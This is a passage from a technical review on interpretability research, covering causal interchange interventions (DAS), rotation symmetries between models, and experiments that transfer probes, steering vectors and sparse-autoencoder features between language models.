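A variable might also appear after pretraining, when developers train a model to follow instructions and solve problems. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) looked for the carry variable in addition problems at two checkpoints from this stage of Olmo-3-7B's training. The first was saved after training on example answers, and the second after further training on preferences and on problems with checkable answers.

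Dalton used Boundless DAS and counted a swap as successful only if it produced the exact predicted answer. In 24 + 38 = 62, for example, removing the carry into the tens column should give 52, with the ones digit unchanged. On 64 new pairs of problems, swaps succeeded once at the first checkpoint (1.6%) and eight times at the second (12.5%). Replacing the whole state over eight tokens never produced the predicted answer.

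Yet linear probes could read the carry about equally well at both checkpoints. At the last token of the prompt, their accuracy, averaged over layers, was 71% and 74%, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. Pushing the state along the probe's direction made the predicted answer no more likely than pushing it along random directions. Based on probes alone, the carry would be dated to the first checkpoint or earlier, but the swaps don't provide a convincing date.

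The rise from one success to eight might mean that later training made the carry slightly easier to control, but so few successes are weak evidence. Dalton points out that the carry could be spread over many tokens or stored non-linearly, or the search could have used the wrong sites or trained poorly. It's also possible that the model doesn't add column by column, in which case there would be no carry variable to find at any checkpoint. The failed search for a carry in Llama makes this last explanation more plausible, because the two models come from different families.

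## Does a subspace found in one model work in another?

Suppose DAS finds a single direction for subject number halfway through the layers of Pythia-1B, and another halfway through those of Llama-3.2 1B. The models match in depth and rank, but they might still encode number in unrelated ways. For example, the direction for "plural" might lie close to the direction for "several objects" in one model and close to the direction for words ending in "s" in the other. A stricter test translates Pythia's direction into Llama's coordinates and swaps activations along it there, with no further search. This can succeed only if number relates similarly to other represented concepts in both models.

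Steele and colleagues transferred subspaces between types of context, and Boguraev and colleagues transferred directions between languages. Each transfer was within one model, where the coordinates stay the same. Transferring a subspace between models requires a map between their coordinates, and the conclusions that a successful transfer supports depend on how researchers obtain that map.

### Rotating a model changes its directions but not its behavior

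Take a finished model and a rotation Q, a matrix for which QᵀQ is the identity. Suppose a layer reads the residual stream h through a matrix W_in and writes its result back through W_out. Replace W_in with W_in Qᵀ and W_out with Q W_out, do the same in every layer, and adjust the embedding and the unembedding in the same way. The stream is now Qh instead of h, and each layer reads

(W_in Qᵀ)(Qh) = W_in h

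Every layer therefore computes what it did before, and the outputs don't change. A direction a in the old model becomes Qa in the new one, and swapping along it gives

Qh_base + (Qa)(Qa)ᵀ(Qh_source − Qh_base) = Q[h_base + a aᵀ(h_source − h_base)]

This is the original model's swapped state, rotated by Q. Every swap has the same effect in both models, so their IIA is identical. But the two directions can look unrelated. If Q is a quarter turn in two dimensions, a = (0.6, 0.8) becomes (−0.8, 0.6), and the cosine between them is 0.

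A low cosine between directions from two models doesn't show whether the directions represent the same variable. The cosine of two random directions in d dimensions has an average absolute value of about √(2/(πd)), which is 0.03 for 768 dimensions and 0.01 for 4,096. Unrelated variables would typically give cosines this small, but so would the same variable in two models with unrelated coordinates.

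Some features of real models seem to limit this freedom. Before a layer reads the stream, it normalizes the vector to a standard length and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The gains single out particular coordinates, but we can multiply them into the next weight matrix without changing the model. As Murphy and Brostow (2026) show in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, only the normalization of length then matters. It rules out changes of coordinates that stretch some directions more than others, but it allows every rotation. (LayerNorm, the version in GPT-2 and Pythia, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which makes one direction special.)

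Training may also limit the freedom. The usual optimizers for language models adjust the step size separately for each weight, so their updates depend on how the model is rotated and could favor features that lie along single coordinates.

Two models with the same vocabulary can represent "is" and "are" in different directions, but the shared vocabulary gives researchers matching points from which to estimate a rotation. Models descended from the same weights may not need one. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports transferring steering vectors that improve mathematical reasoning between the base, instruction-tuned and mathematical versions of the same Qwen model, and between two versions of a Llama model, without any map. Most transfers gave some of the improvement. This is evidence that fine-tuning largely preserves coordinates, but it doesn't show that independently trained models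 share them.

### Nine copies of Pythia-70M

*Polymorphism Is Rotation*, released in May 2026, compares nine copies of Pythia-70M that differ in their random seeds. It uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. If two copies had the same coordinates, an autoencoder trained on one should also reconstruct the other's vectors.

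The score is explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average vector. Without a map between the copies, scores on another copy ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 and were negative at all the deeper sites. The orthogonal Procrustes method takes two models' states on the same text and finds the rotation that brings them closest together. Fitting this rotation alone for each pair of copies raised scores to between 0.85 and 0.99.

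The rotations themselves look random. The distance of a rotation R from the identity I satisfies

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R)

where tr(R) adds up the cosines between each coordinate axis and its rotated image. If the two copies' coordinates are unrelated, these cosines nearly cancel, and for d = 512 the distance is √1,024 = 32.00. The measured average was 31.99. The rotations were also no closer to a mere reordering of the axes than random rotations would be. If the optimizer had strongly tied features to single coordinates, we would expect something close to a reordering, so its influence here seems to be small.

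Reconstruction alone is not enough evidence that the copies learn the same features up to a rotation. The study also included a small network with 104,000 parameters, trained to check sequences of brackets. An autoencoder in that experiment reconstructed random noise with a score of 0.94 to 0.98, as long as the noise had the same average and covariance as the real states. A high score may therefore only mean that the rotation lined up the directions in which the states vary most, which may not include subject number.

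Individual features matched less well. Across pairs of Pythia copies, the rotation raised the average correlation between a feature's activity in one copy and in the other from between 0.01 and 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44, which still leaves much of the difference unexplained.

The steering experiments test what happens without a map. In the bracket network, five copies shared their input and output weights, and only the layers between them differed. Vectors from one copy, added unchanged to the others, had three kinds of result:

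- A vector for the depth of nested brackets worked about as well as in its own copy. The shared output weights fix this direction.
- A vector that suppresses the "invalid sequence" signal worked only at about four times the strength.
- A vector for closing brackets did damage. At a strength that had no effect in its own copy, it lowered accuracy in the others by 18 percentage points.

The study calls this last kind of transfer "inverted". In the Pythia copies, which share no weights, all three vectors tested (for sentiment, for a preference between names, and for the size of numbers) fell into this category. They changed another copy's predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as their own copy's. The term is misleading because the study measured the size of these changes, not their direction. The result shows that a vector in the wrong coordinates can be disruptive, but not that it makes a positive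 text negative. The study recommends rotating a vector before moving it, but doesn't report testing this.

Coordinates also drift within a single training run. In one Pythia copy, the rotation between step 3,000 and step 143,000 was a distance of 16.81 from the identity, which corresponds to an average cosine of 0.72 between an axis and its rotated version. Applying the rotation raised the reconstruction score across these checkpoints from −0.86 to 0.73. A direction found early in training could therefore stop working later even if the model keeps the variable.

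### Similar feature spaces in different models

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared how features relate to one another, which avoided the need for the models to share coordinates. They ran two models on the same text and paired each autoencoder feature in one with the feature in the other whose activity was most correlated with it. They dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no top word in common, and features that had several partners. They then compared the two sets of directions using SVCCA, which finds linear combinations of directions that match across the models, and representational similarity analysis (RSA), which measures whether features that are far apart in one model are also far apart in the other.

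Middle layers were the most similar. For layer 11 of Gemma-2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. RSA was lower, at 0.195, but still far above its random baseline of 0.0004. The models therefore arranged features similarly if we allow for stretching, but the distances between features matched only loosely. This difference resembles the disagreement over whether models converge on distances or only on neighbors.

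The filters typically kept about 20% of the pairs, so the result covers only a selected part of each feature space. Similarity also varied with the subject and the pair of models. Features for countries scored 0.72 when Lan and colleagues compared Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M, but 0.39 between two Gemma models, which was not clearly better than random pairing. All the comparisons were between related models, because pairing features by their activity on each token requires the same tokenizer. The results therefore don't show whether Pythia's features match Llama's.

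### Swapping a variable between two networks

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, extends DAS to swaps between networks. The method learns a rotation for each model that brings the variable into a shared set of coordinates:

1. Each model i gets its own rotation Q_i, with an overall scale. It turns the state h_i into a vector whose first k coordinates should hold the variable, and whose other coordinates hold everything else.
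2. One model runs on the base input and the other on the source input. The first k coordinates from the source replace those from the base.
3. The inverse of the receiving model's rotation turns the result back into an ordinary state, and the receiving model finishes its run.
4. As in DAS, gradient descent adjusts only the rotations, so that the output matches the answer the causal model predicts.
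5. Training covers swaps in both directions between the models, and also swaps within each model, which discourage the rotations from using irrelevant information.
6. The final score is the IIA on new swaps, in whichever direction works worst.

With D as the matrix that keeps only the first k coordinates, the swap from model j into model i is

h_i′ = Q_i⁻¹[(I − D) Q_i h_base + D Q_j h_source]

If i and j are the same model, this is an ordinary DAS swap.

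Most of the experiments use small networks that count. The network receives between 1 and 20 items, then a signal, and has to produce as many responses as there were items. Some networks are GRUs, which carry a single state from each token to the next, and others are two-layer transformers.

The count transferred well between GRUs trained from different seeds on this task. Grant also trained GRUs on variants, such as giving the number of items modulo 4 or rounding it to the nearest multiple of 3. DAS found a number variable in each of these networks, but swaps between networks trained on different tasks worked less well than swaps within one network. So two networks can each have a number variable without the contents being interchangeable, and searching each network separately would not have revealed this.

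Similarly, the count in a counting network was interchangeable with the number of remaining operations in an arithmetic network, but less so with that network's running total. Limiting the running total to small values made it more interchangeable with the count, though still less so than the number of remaining operations. The arithmetic network seems to represent these two quantities differently, even though both are numbers.

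### Where correlation and intervention disagree

Grant compared these scores with RSA and centered kernel alignment (CKA). Both measure whether two models represent the same pairs of inputs as similar, and neither involves any intervention.

For the input embeddings of two GRUs, swaps transferred well but RSA was low. This disagreement is partly due to how RSA was calculated, since RSA rose nearly to its maximum when Grant replaced the rank correlation in its formula with an ordinary correlation.

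The correlational measures RSA and CKA gave the hidden states of GRUs and transformers a fairly high similarity, but swaps between them mostly failed. A GRU stores the count in its state and updates it with each token, while these transformers recount the earlier tokens at every step. Replacing one state in the transformer therefore doesn't change the count it uses next. These measures detect similar information in the two states but not this difference in how the networks use it.

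Swap tests can also be too easy to pass. In model stitching, an older method, a learned map turns one model's entire state into a replacement for the other's. Stitching between the GRUs worked almost perfectly with a map of rank 2, whereas DAS and Model Alignment Search needed about four dimensions. Grant's explanation is that a stitched state only has to be good enough to produce each answer. The map can draw on parts of the source state that the source model never uses, and it replaces the entire receiving state, so its output doesn't have to be compatible with anything left in place.

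In a test on larger models, Grant fine-tuned copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Qwen model on either toxic or non-toxic text. Swaps between two toxic copies worked better than swaps between a toxic and a non-toxic copy. The experiment shows that the method can detect a difference caused by fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that the method can match a variable across families, because all the copies started from the same weights.

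### A map trained on the task can create the match

Some rotation turns any given direction into any other of the same length. So if DAS finds one direction for number in Pythia and one in Llama, a rotation can map the first onto the second regardless of what else the models have in common. In 2,048 dimensions, a rotation has about 2.1 million adjustable numbers, more than enough to fit a few hundred sentence pairs.

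Model Alignment Search has this weakness because it trains its rotations on the answers to the task. For a variable with two values, success would add little to two separate DAS searches. The rotations can bring the two lines together, and the scale can adjust the distance between "singular" and "plural". A count from 1 to 20 is a harder test, since all the values have to line up at once. The failures are informative in either case, because a rotation can't fit everything. (Non-linear maps lose even this advantage, since they can fit any network.)

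Fitting the map on general text avoids the problem, because the map has to match the two models' states across thousands of unrelated sentences, and getting a verb right doesn't improve the fit. If a direction for grammatical number then works in the other model, the map can't have learned this from the task.

### Maps fitted on general text

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether directions found in one model work in another, using Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma-3 12B at about 44% of each model's depth. For each pair of models, they fitted a linear map on 12,800 Wikipedia passages, then used it to transfer directions for whether an answer is true and whether a review is positive. They fitted the map without the texts or labels for either concept.

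They moved directions in two roles, and the distinction matters for DAS. A probe reads a value from the state, while a steering vector writes to it. The DAS swap does both along the same direction a. If an invertible map M turns model A's states into model B's, the corresponding swap in B is

h_B′ = h_B + (M a)(M⁻ᵀ a)ᵀ(h_B,source − h_B)

where M⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of M. The swap now reads along M⁻ᵀa and writes along Ma. These are the same vector if M is a rotation, but not in general. If M doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, a = (0.6, 0.8) becomes (1.2, 0.4) for writing and (0.3, 1.6) for reading. Two models could thus share a variable exactly, and an ordinary DAS swap along Ma would still partly fail.

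Sadeghi and Becker found that probes transferred between models more reliably than steering vectors. Probes from another model kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance performance of the model's own probe. Transferred steering vectors had 44 to 93% of the effect of the model's own vector, and they retained less than the probe did in 11 of 12 cases. The 12 cases come from only three models, so they aren't independent. The maps also fitted the concept texts less well than Wikipedia text, which may explain part of the loss.

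The probe result is weaker evidence of a shared causal variable than the steering result. Applying A's probe through the map means predicting the probe's score in A from B's state, and the linear fit can pick up anything in B's state that correlates with that score, whether or not B uses it. Steering works only if B responds to the change.

Murphy and Brostow tested whether a rotation is enough to map directions from one model to another, which fitting a general linear map can't show. They compared 17 models from the Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 families. For each word, they computed the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, now or later in the text. They fitted a rotation between two models using the directions for 6,000 words, then used it to map the directions for 300 other words.

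A good transfer should also reproduce side effects. For example, pushing a model toward "dog" should raise the probability of "puppy" much more than that of "carburetor". Murphy and Brostow measured the changes for 2,499 other words and correlated them with the changes caused by the receiving model's own direction. The table gives averages over 56 cross-family transfers.

| Map between the models | Middle layers | Late layers |
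|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Rotation, with axes rescaled to each model's own spread | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Best linear map | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Best linear map between output vectors alone | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Rotation fitted on shuffled words | 0 or below | 0 or below |

The rotation did 92% as well as the best linear map, and rescaling the axes made up nearly all of the difference. This is the strongest evidence here that separately trained families arrange part of their internal space alike. However, the maps in the fourth row reach 0.68 using only each model's final vectors for the words, without any of the layers, so much of the agreement may reflect how words relate to one another in any large body of text.

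It is also unclear how far the result extends to variables like subject number. Murphy and Brostow moved directions for output words. In late layers, the difference between the directions for "are" and "is" may be close to the DAS direction, but in early layers, at the noun, the model may represent number in a form that has little to do with either verb. Researchers could test this by fitting a rotation between Pythia-1B and Llama-3.2 1B on ordinary text, using it to map Pythia's DAS direction into Llama, and comparing its effect with those of Llama's own DAS direction and a direction carried over by a shuffled map. Sadeghi and Becker moved probes and steering vectors, so their study doesn't include this test either.

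Other work has used learned maps to transfer interventions. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) reported that interventions on internal states can transfer between large language models. According to Sadeghi and Becker, such studies mostly transfer steering vectors and judge them by the behavior they produce in the receiving model. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) describes maps from smaller to larger models that also transferred steering vectors successfully. The maps were fitted on general text, with some chat data for instruction-tuned models.

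*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) uses learned affine maps (linear maps plus a constant shift) to move sparse autoencoders, probes and steering vectors between models of different sizes in the same family. Sadeghi and Becker point out that it tests probes and steering vectors on different pairs of models, so its results can't show which of the two transfers better.
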